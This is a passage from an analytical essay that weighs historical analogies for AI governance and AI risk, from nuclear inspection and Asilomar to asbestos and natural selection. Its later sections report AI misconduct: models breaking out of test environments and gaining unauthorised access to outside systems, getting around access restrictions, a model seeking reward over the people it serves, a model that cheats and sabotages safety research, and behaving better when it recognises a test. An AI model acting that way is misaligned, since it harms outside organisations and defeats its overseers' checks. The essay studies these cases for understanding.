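The third use needs hardly any similarity, since it only shows that serious people have considered such ideas before. The other two need more than Hatz suggests. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) adapts "mutual assured destruction" into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival states hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. Using the analogy to predict that this threat would keep the peace, rather than just to name the idea, requires showing that the rivals could detect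 each other's projects and credibly threaten them, as nuclear powers can with missiles.

A warning from history also applies to AI only if the same cause is present in both cases. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. One of the works that Hatz reviews concludes that rivals will also reject an AI treaty that locks in one country's lead. That is plausible because the Soviet Union objected to unequal terms, which could recur with any valuable technology. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case, or that made no recommendations about AI. The 43 works in the review are therefore a good sample for studying how people use the comparison, but not for judging how many scholars find it useful.

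Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for RAND, compares four technologies: nuclear power and weapons, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He suggests that a nuclear-style international structure may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. The internet's looser governance may suit AI with minimal risks. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain might need something like the rules for genetic engineering. He advises caution about copying the governance of encryption.

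This is a better way to use history than asking whether AI as a whole is like nuclear technology, because each recommendation comes with the conditions under which it applies. But the same AI model can move from one category to another, since training it may take a huge data centre while running it takes far less equipment. Once a developer publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, an AI that looked like a nuclear plant becomes about as easy to obtain as a laboratory microbe.

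### What nanotechnology policy achieved

In 2023 Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley of Arizona State University, writing in The Conversation, called nanotechnology "the artificial intelligence of its time". They argued that people in AI were ignoring its main lesson, which is to involve many kinds of people early, including those who do not know the technical details. They said nanotechnology's leaders worked with activists, educators and scholars as well as developers, which produced partnerships, agreed standards and international initiatives that "laid the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive". They wrote that the White House, by contrast, preferred to consult the heads of AI companies.

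Maynard co-chaired the US government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he knows the history well but is also assessing his own work. The partnerships and standards existed, but it is much less clear whether nanotechnology thrived because of them. Maynard and Dudley point out that some advances in AI rely on nanotechnology-based hardware, but chipmakers had been shrinking transistors for decades before Congress asked for public input in 2003. They also cite protests and the bombings of researchers as proof that fears of a backlash were well grounded, but the protests and attacks never amounted to a public revolt.

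Early engagement on nanotechnology also depended on most people having no firm opinion, so organisers could start a discussion before the sides had formed. That is no longer true of AI, which people use at work and at home and already argue about. Officials should still consult them, and their direct experience may be a further reason to do so, but officials should not expect the consultation to calm the debate.

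Research on hazards has a stronger record. Toxicologists had public money to test nanotubes before most companies used them in quantity. Their results led to a recommended limit on nanotubes in workplace air and, in Europe, a cancer label for the most dangerous shapes. Both measures relied on existing fibre science and chemicals law. AI has less comparable science and law to build on, so equally early funding might take longer to produce a usable rule.

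Nanotechnology policy also tested voluntary disclosure. In 2008 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to report which nanomaterials they made and what they knew about the risks. In its interim report in January 2009, the agency counted 29 companies and 123 materials, and estimated that about 90% of the different nanomaterials likely to be on sale were missing. It did not require companies to report until 2017. Companies had little to gain from volunteering, since a report could attract regulators and help competitors. AI companies have similar reasons to stay silent, although the best-known ones also face more public pressure to disclose.

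*Good governance as a response to discontents?* (Ulnicane and colleagues, 2021) drew lessons for AI from the literature on several emerging technologies. It recommended that government, companies and civil society all take part in governance, and that the state mediate between interests as well as reduce risks. It also recommended that developers put social benefit first, that countries collaborate, and that AI policy learn from computing ethics and from "responsible innovation", an approach to research policy that overlaps with anticipatory governance.

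The advice that countries should collaborate has the best support from nanotechnology. OECD members shared the work of testing nanomaterials and agreed in 2013 to use their existing chemical test methods and rules, adapted where necessary. They could do this because they had accepted one another's chemical safety data since the 1980s. Governments have no equally settled tests for AI, so they would have to agree on measurements before they could share results. The advice to put social benefit first is harder to check. Nanotechnology's promoters also promised to benefit society, and officials cannot use such a promise to decide which projects to refuse.

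### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an AI regulator modelled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission licenses power plants and other nuclear facilities in the United States, mainly to prevent accidents, whereas the IAEA checks that countries which have promised not to build nuclear weapons are keeping that promise.

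IAEA inspectors work largely by accounting. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the declaration with measurements, seals and camera records. The agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the rough amount from which someone could make a bomb. Accounting works because every bomb needs such material, and producing it takes large plants. The material also gives off radiation, which helps inspectors find it. Even so, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme before 1991 while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Inspection also depends on someone acting on what the inspectors find. North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

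The closest equivalent in AI to fissile material is the advanced chip. Hatz summarises the 2024 argument by Sastry and colleagues that governments can influence who gets chips because they are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. The same researchers list two weaknesses in the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect, and releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Someone with one copy of a model can make a thousand more for almost nothing, while a country needs more plutonium for each additional bomb.

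Inspectors can also learn more about purpose from uranium than from chips. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to about 3 to 5%, while weapons use roughly 90%, so measuring the enrichment gives an inspector some evidence of what the owner intends. A chip looks the same whether it is training a weather model or a system for attacking computer networks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues more broadly that AI is fundamentally different from nuclear technology because it is a general-purpose technology. This is a strong argument against having one agency supervise every use of AI, but a weaker one against inspecting only the largest training runs, because those need so many chips in one place or in closely linked places.

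Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that focusing on chips could make AI treaties about as verifiable as nuclear ones, if governments develop the verification methods in advance. So AI partly meets the condition. An inspectorate could plausibly count chips and check declared training runs, but it could not recall a leaked model, and it would miss more training runs as developers learned to do the same training with less hardware. It would also need political support. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, say that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

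### A halt like the one before Asilomar

Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar the next year to set the conditions for resuming. Relatively few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public grants and the good opinion of colleagues. The forbidden experiments were easy to describe. A scientist had little to gain from doing one secretly, because the reward came from publishing it. The pause before the meeting lasted only about seven months, and nobody yet had a product to sell.

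Katja Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, investigated whether the conference was a model for dealing with AI risks well in advance. She found that the dangers that prompted it were relatively immediate. The biologists were worried about experiments that colleagues could do that year, so the conference is a poor example of scientists giving up something valuable to prevent a distant harm. It is a better precedent for pausing a particular kind of AI experiment that a laboratory is about to run.

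AI meets the first condition better than one might expect, since only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. It does not meet the second, because these companies compete for customers and investors, keep many of their methods secret and operate in rival countries. A company that secretly broke a pause could profit from the result without publishing anything.

The companies have sometimes agreed on principles. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, held an AI conference at Asilomar, where participants drew up 23 principles. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Both Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the list. Unlike the 1975 agreement, however, the list did not specify which experiments laboratories should defer or which precautions would allow them to resume. In an open letter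 in March 2023, the institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company announced a pause.

About 300 people marked the anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting there in February 2025, with AI as one of five themes. The group was broader than the original one, which critics had called too narrow, but it produced separate appeals instead of a single scheme. A small group of specialists who depend on the same funders can agree on a rule more easily than a representative group can, so people who cite Asilomar as a model should say which kind of group they want. Governments would probably have to enforce a halt to AI development. In that case, arms control is the better precedent, but it brings back the problem of verification.

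### Examiners who work inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, an independent evaluator, access much like its own staff's. It compared them to resident bank examiners. According to *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced a similar plan with four outside organisations, including METR. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

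In the United States, federal examiners work full time on the largest banks, often from offices inside them. They can see internal documents and question staff as problems arise, so they do not have to rely on what a bank chooses to report. This part of the comparison fits AI companies well. They too have internal records that outsiders would struggle to understand from published summaries, and their most capable models may run internally long before the public can use them.

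But bank supervision involves more than placing examiners inside banks. The law requires banks to show regulators their records, and regulators can order a bank to change its conduct. Regulators also have agreed measures, such as how much of its own capital a bank holds against losses. No law requires Anthropic to host METR, METR cannot order the company to do anything, and measures of how dangerous a model is are much less settled than capital ratios.

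Even with these powers, resident examiners can miss problems or fail to get them fixed. About 65 of them were on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 but missed the problems in a trading group that lost some $6 billion. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, who had seen many of its problems but had not made the bank fix them. METR's access may help it detect problems, but the arrangement includes no means of enforcing fixes.

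METR has one advantage over bank examiners, who normally have to keep their findings confidential: it can publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, METR estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that can publicly contradict its host has some independence. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check the most important part of the reasoning. A public regulator could see the same material without publishing it, and this confidentiality is one reason banks have accepted such close inspection.

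The 2008 nanomaterials scheme suggests another limit of voluntary access. Unlike banks, companies under a voluntary arrangement can opt out, and those that expect embarrassing findings have the most reason to do so.

### Whether metaphors change opinions about AI policy

People who worry about misleading comparisons often assume that these comparisons change what the public wants governments to do. The best-known evidence is an experiment on crime that Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky published in 2011. People who read that crime was a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than people who read that it was a "virus". Maas notes that most people in the virus group still preferred law and order, but by a smaller majority. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, warns that writers on political language often define "frame" loosely and then credit it with effects that researchers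 found for something else. Several experiments on AI show why this warning matters.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 Americans, 718 of whom had read several pages about either recommendation systems or the language models behind chatbots. Some read humanlike wording, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", while others read the same content in mechanical terms, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers compared changes on 13 measures, including whether people might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works. When they pooled the two technologies, 12 of the 13 results favoured no difference between the wordings, and the other was inconclusive.

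The other 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which said that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Their view of AI's effect on society became more negative. The Bayes factor was 147,324, meaning that the data were that many times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. This measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. Confidence in safety testing also fell, with a Bayes factor of about 37, but people answered different questions about it before and after reading, which could explain some of the shift. The articles contained many explicit claims about danger, so we cannot attribute the effect to the nuclear comparison. Hou and colleagues asked what people thought of AI, not which policies they supported.

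The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested metaphors in surveys of 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher among people who read that AI "echoes" the biases of society and of people in power than among people who read nothing. A version without the part about power raised agreement by only 1.75%, which was not statistically significant. Among people who read that AI "amplifies" bias, belief that AI is unbiased was about 4% lower.

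These effects are small, and the metaphors may not have caused them, because both messages also said outright that society is biased and that AI can cause real harm. A fair test would have compared each message with the same message without the word "echo" or "amplify", but the comparison group received no message. The results that FrameWorks Institute presents in favour of the two metaphors concern only beliefs about bias, although the surveys also measured support for policies such as audits and a new federal regulator.

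GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* measured policy preferences. Researchers told every participant that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China, and some then read a news article. An article quoting Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war lowered support for more US investment in military AI by 27%. The other two articles had little effect, although one of them quoted Stephen Hawking and gave the same warning about war. The study tested three articles on two policy questions, so the one notable result could be partly luck. Because every participant had read the phrase "arms race", the experiment also can't show the effect of the phrase.

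Smaller studies fit this pattern. Obozintsev showed university students articles that presented AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, or as both. The combined version made their emotions more positive, but no version changed their opinions about AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked over 12,000 Americans for their own metaphors for AI. According to Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, the warmth and competence these metaphors implied predicted people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, even after controlling for demographics. But people who already distrust AI are more likely to call it a thief, so the metaphor may result from the opinion rather than cause it.

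The evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that seeing a single word or image once changes what the public wants from AI policy. Years of repetition could have a larger effect, and so could a comparison that reaches the few people who write the rules. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes an experiment in which American state legislators responded to stories about AI as much as to expert information. The experiment measured their interest in the material, not how they voted, and a story about one person's experience with AI is different from a comparison with the IAEA.

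## Comparisons about how advanced AI could cause harm

People who want AI inspected or halted assume that it could do serious harm, and people also use analogies to argue about that assumption. Two common analogies are reassuring: alarm about AI is another grey goo, and AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly. People who are more worried use three others: self-improving AI will grow out of control like a replicator, AI is the next asbestos, and training works like natural selection, so AI systems will end up with goals nobody intended. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is relevant to all five.

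### Alarm about AI as another grey goo

In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) records harsher dismissals. Some critics called worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "Rapture of the Nerds" nonsense, and an American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". People who take this view can cite grey goo, which alarmed newspaper readers although nobody ever built the machines. The analogy implies that the feared AI will not arrive either, or at least not soon enough to be worth planning for.

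Assemblers were never built because the chemistry was extremely hard and no customer wanted a machine that could gather its own raw materials and copy itself. Neither reason applies to AI. Developers found methods that kept working as they added computing power, and customers paid for the improvements.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Some of the results were:

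| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by how long they take a skilled person | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
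| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its AI agents, that solves one such problem, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

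AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, reports a worse record for AI forecasts than Todd does. By September it had settled five predictions and counted only one as correct. The other four had expected too much too soon, including the forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The two records are compatible, because prominent predictions often come from company leaders, and Todd also found that company leaders were too optimistic, though only slightly. Neither list is a random sample, and Todd was partly grading his own predictions. But the disputes about AI are now over whether a given ability arrived early or late, a question that never came up for assemblers because none were built.

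A better version of the comparison starts from the most convincing argument against accidental grey goo, which was that a desktop factory could do everything useful without the dangerous abilities. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) made a similar case about AI, arguing that developers could supply superhuman abilities as many separate, bounded services without building a single agent that pursues goals of its own. That may still happen, but so far companies have competed to sell general-purpose agents that work for hours with little supervision, because customers will pay for a system they don't have to watch. The most serious disanalogy with grey goo is that AI companies have a strong reason to make models that act independently, whereas manufacturers had no reason to make nanomachines that forage.

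Fears about superintelligence still resemble the fear of deliberately built grey goo in one way. Both are untested, because nobody has built either. The fact that forecasts were too low also doesn't show that capable AI is dangerous. Someone could accept every number in the table and still expect such systems to be easy to control, but they would need an argument about control, which the history of grey goo doesn't provide.

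### Self-improving AI as a runaway replicator

Some comparisons between AI and replicators borrow the idea of growth whose products drive further growth. In the essay that brought grey goo to a wide audience, Bill Joy worried about robots as well as nanomachines, because "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". I. J. Good, a mathematician, had described a related process in 1965, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI already speeds up AI research and that this "could compound on itself extremely rapidly".

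Copying a trained AI model is far easier than copying an assembler would be, but running a thousand copies still takes a thousand times the computing power. Most people who make the argument today therefore worry less about the number of copies than about how fast each generation of models improves on the last.

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results:

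| Models and method | Progress since October 2025, relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. So the feedback exists, but it still involves human researchers. The figures are for well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower.

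A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra starts from the fact that progress comes from two sources, more computing power for training and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms had supplied two thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that

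speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, labour must rise ninefold for algorithms to improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for uncertainty with a range of four to nine, then raises the figure to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

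That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools are long out of date, but nothing suggests that people have since become better at estimating their own speed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption that computing power for experiments did not change. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a similar formula, with labour to the power 0.55 and research computing to the power 0.45. If both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise progress by only 46%. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below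 half. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the speed-up, but that does not show how much computing power went to experiments.

This matters because the comparison with replicators depends on what limits the feedback. Drexler's machines doubled at a fixed pace until they ran out of material. Feedback in AI counts as a runaway only if each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. Suppose there is feedback and the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings then take about four and a half years if each takes 20% less time than the last, ten years if each takes the same time, and about 26 years if each takes 20% longer.

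Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into stages and asks how strong each one is. He is most impressed by how much research labour better models have supplied. He is less sure how much extra labour can achieve without extra computing power. The speed-up so far counts against economists who expected limited computing power to hold back progress immediately, but it could still do so later. He thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "still could go either way".

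*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, which the comparison depends on most.

The most important difference is where the loop gets its supplies. A foraging replicator takes energy and materials from its surroundings, whereas AI research depends on chips and electricity that people buy, much as Drexler's factory stops when its owner cuts the power. This dependence gives people a means of control, but a company whose models are improving twice as fast has a strong reason not to use it. It also works only while the models stay on their owner's machines. Neither METR's report nor the replies to it show an AI system obtaining its own hardware,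 so Joy's version of a runaway, in which machines spread on their own, remains untested.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

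### AI as the next asbestos

In 2019, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard Law School said, "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos." He meant that it ends up everywhere without anyone deciding to install it, and that people may discover its ill effects only when it is too hard to remove. In 2025, the writer Cory Doctorow also described AI as asbestos in the walls of society, which would take a generation to dig it out. The Institute for Law & AI lists a similar analogy, AI as a "societal pollutant".

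The comparison between asbestos and AI rests on two properties, delayed harm and difficulty of removal. Asbestos has both because its fibres last for decades in lungs and in walls. AI has no single mechanism like this, so the comparison has to be judged separately for each kind of harm.

Documented incidents with AI agents do not fit the pattern of delayed harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by the company's model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. The effect was almost immediate in each case, and Anthropic judged the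 real-world impact minimal.

Finding out what the models had done took time. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that Anthropic's search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. In August the company found the missing transcripts and, with them, a fourth incident from January.

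The break-in went unnoticed for seven months, which is a long time but much shorter than the 20 to 50 years that asbestos disease takes to appear. The causes of the delay also differ, because a doctor in 1930 could not have found a mesothelioma that had yet to grow, whereas Anthropic could have found the January incident at any time by reading a file it already had. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. That search was much more thorough than anyone could make of workers' lungs, though Claude may miss signs of its own misconduct that a different reviewer would notice. In all four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, so the incidents are better evidence of weak supervision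 than of a hidden property of the model.

These cases cover only harms that are recorded in computer logs. The comparison with asbestos is more plausible for gradual effects on people, such as the loss of a skill they no longer practise. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked at doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, and changes in workload or in the patients may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it is harmful and easy to miss, because the doctors' results look fine while the AI is on. Researchers still measured it within months, but they would need much longer to learn whether people who train with AI from the start ever acquire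 the skill.

Technologies also differ in how hard they are to remove. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. People noticed almost at once, and the company withdrew the update within days. Builders could not have removed asbestos from a million houses that quickly. But when OpenAI tried to retire the underlying model that August, many users objected, and it restored access for paying customers. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but users' attachment to it may make that difficult, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

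Asbestos also differs from AI in that it stayed the same for a century, so evidence from old exposures applied to new ones. Developers replace AI models every few months. This gives each model less time to do slow harm, but a ten-year study of one model would produce findings about a product that nobody still uses. For slow harms that many models share, such as dependence or lost skills, studies of people will be more useful than studies of any particular model.

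### Training as natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers will not be able to give a superintelligence the goals they intend. Their main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people came to want things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex and sweet food, rather than descendants above all else. They now use contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners. The property Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from evolution is that a process that rewards one thing produces minds that want something else.

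A plausible mechanism is that training adjusts a model based only on how well its behaviour scores, so two different goals that produce the same behaviour during training get the same score. In work published in 2022, researchers demonstrated this by training an AI player to reach a coin in a simple video game, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the player often ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only in the training levels.

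In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 language model from different stages of a single training run that left out the usual safety training. They taught each version that the system grading it wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. The more training a version had received, the more often it sided with the grader over the people it was supposed to serve.

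This supports the idea that training can produce unintended goals, but it fits badly with the evolutionary story. Humans do not care much about genetic fitness, which natural selection favored. If o3 had developed as humans did, one would expect it to pursue side effects of a high score and be indifferent to the score. Instead, its goals moved closer to the score. An AI that wants high marks could be dangerous, since it might deceive its graders or take control of the grading, but it is more predictable than one with goals as far from its training as sweeteners are from reproduction. The experiment also used only one model and one training run, so other methods may give different results.

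The researcher Quintin Pope objected to the analogy in 2022 because evolution did not train human minds directly. It selected genomes, which build a brain that then learns from its own rewards during a person's life. Pope thinks this learning is a better match for AI training than evolution is, and people do often come to value what rewarded them. His objection is strong against treating human evolution as a single large experiment that AI developers are about to repeat. It is weaker against the claim that training can produce the wrong goal, because the video-game player acquired one without any genome.

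The strongest disanalogy is that developers can intervene. Evolution could not foresee contraceptives, test people's reactions to them and revise the brain. The researchers who moved the coin in the video game also found that placing it at random in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more worrying case, in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Apparently the model had been learning what kind of character cheats, and the instruction, which has no equivalent in natural selection, changed what it learned.

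But developers can correct only what they can detect. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had reduced o3's covert rule-breaking from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The model had also become more likely to recognise when it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, developers can learn little from a better score about how it will behave outside tests.

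The comparison with natural selection is therefore a good reason to test for unintended goals, but only weak evidence that they are inevitable. Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that unintended goals would lead to catastrophe. As Eden notes, in careful accounts of the danger, a powerful system harms people out of indifference rather than hatred, because its goals leave no place for them. Whether an AI could become powerful enough to do this depends on the feedback in research, and an animal's evolved tastes offer no evidence about that feedback.

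### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose effects on the economy took decades. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) clarifies that "normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". They expect AI to spread slowly too, which would give people time to notice harms and correct them.

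Electricity was slow to raise factory productivity because owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, which gained them little. Productivity rose much more once they gave each machine its own small motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, because organisations have to change how they work and because people are rightly cautious about using it where mistakes are dangerous. This comparison meets Bartha's first condition better than most of the others because its mechanism is well understood and recurs across several technologies.

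Estimates of AI adoption depend on the measure used. Surveys by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of working-age American adults had used generative AI by August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. Only about 20% had used a personal computer three years after IBM introduced its first. But many people use AI only occasionally. Todd reports that people use AI for 5.7% of work tasks, which is more than most forecasters expected but still a small part of the working week.

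Effects on the economy as a whole are smaller still because, by a rough calculation, using AI to halve the time needed for 5.7% of work would save less than 3% of all working hours, spread over several years. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% over the year, at the low end of its range for the previous two years.

These figures are consistent with the comparison to electricity but do little to confirm it. Todd, who thinks AI may soon transform the world, also predicted that most of the economy would carry on much as before for now. Because both views implied that the 2026 statistics would show little change, these figures give little reason to prefer either, just as a decade without mesothelioma is little evidence that asbestos is safe.

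The most important difference between AI and electrification is that AI can help spread itself. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Users also receive a better model over the internet overnight, without waiting for a new machine. Law, trust and office politics will still cause delays, and those may be the longest. But these differences are reasons to expect AI to spread through office work in less than the forty years electrification took, even if that estimate is about right for hospitals.

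Slow spread through the economy would also not protect against harms that begin inside an AI lab. Anthropic's researchers used their own models without having to wait for other companies to reorganise, and a model can break into a computer system before it goes on sale. The comparison is therefore more reassuring about jobs than about misuse or loss of control.

### A runaway and a slow spread cannot both be right about research

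The comparisons of AI with electricity and with replicators conflict most directly over what happens to AI research. Both could hold for a few years, because AI might improve very fast in laboratories while most offices change slowly, but their longer-run predictions differ.

| Observation | If the replicator comparison is right | If the electricity comparison is right |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress while research computing grows at its old rate | Keeps increasing | Settles at a new pace or slows |
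| Progress on work without clear right answers | Almost as fast as on benchmarks | Much slower than on benchmarks |
| Time organisations need to put a new ability to use | Falls from years to months | Remains years or decades |

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests of whether AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies or breaking with it. They include whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, whether law, schools and labour markets can adapt within years, and whether AI systems materially improve their own training "without human oversight". The self-improvement test is too strict to give much warning, because runaway progress could be well under way while people were still involved. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled even though people were still closely involved.

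The first row of the table would provide evidence sooner. The replicator comparison would gain strong support if Anthropic's pace rises from twice its old rate to four times over the next year while its computing power for experiments grows no faster than before. If the pace stays near twice the old rate, or rises only as fast as the company buys chips, the feedback is weaker than the comparison implies, and governments could slow it by limiting chips. The all-developer figure of 1.4 would also need to rise, since a change at one company may reflect a single good idea or a change in how it measures its models.

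Outsiders can't yet make this observation. They would need to know how much computing power each leading company devotes to experiments each year, and they would need a measure of progress that doesn't run out of difficult questions. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which means its models already answer nearly everything correctly. Progress appears to slow on a saturated test even when it hasn't, so a slowdown on the present index would be poor evidence that AI is following the same path as electricity.
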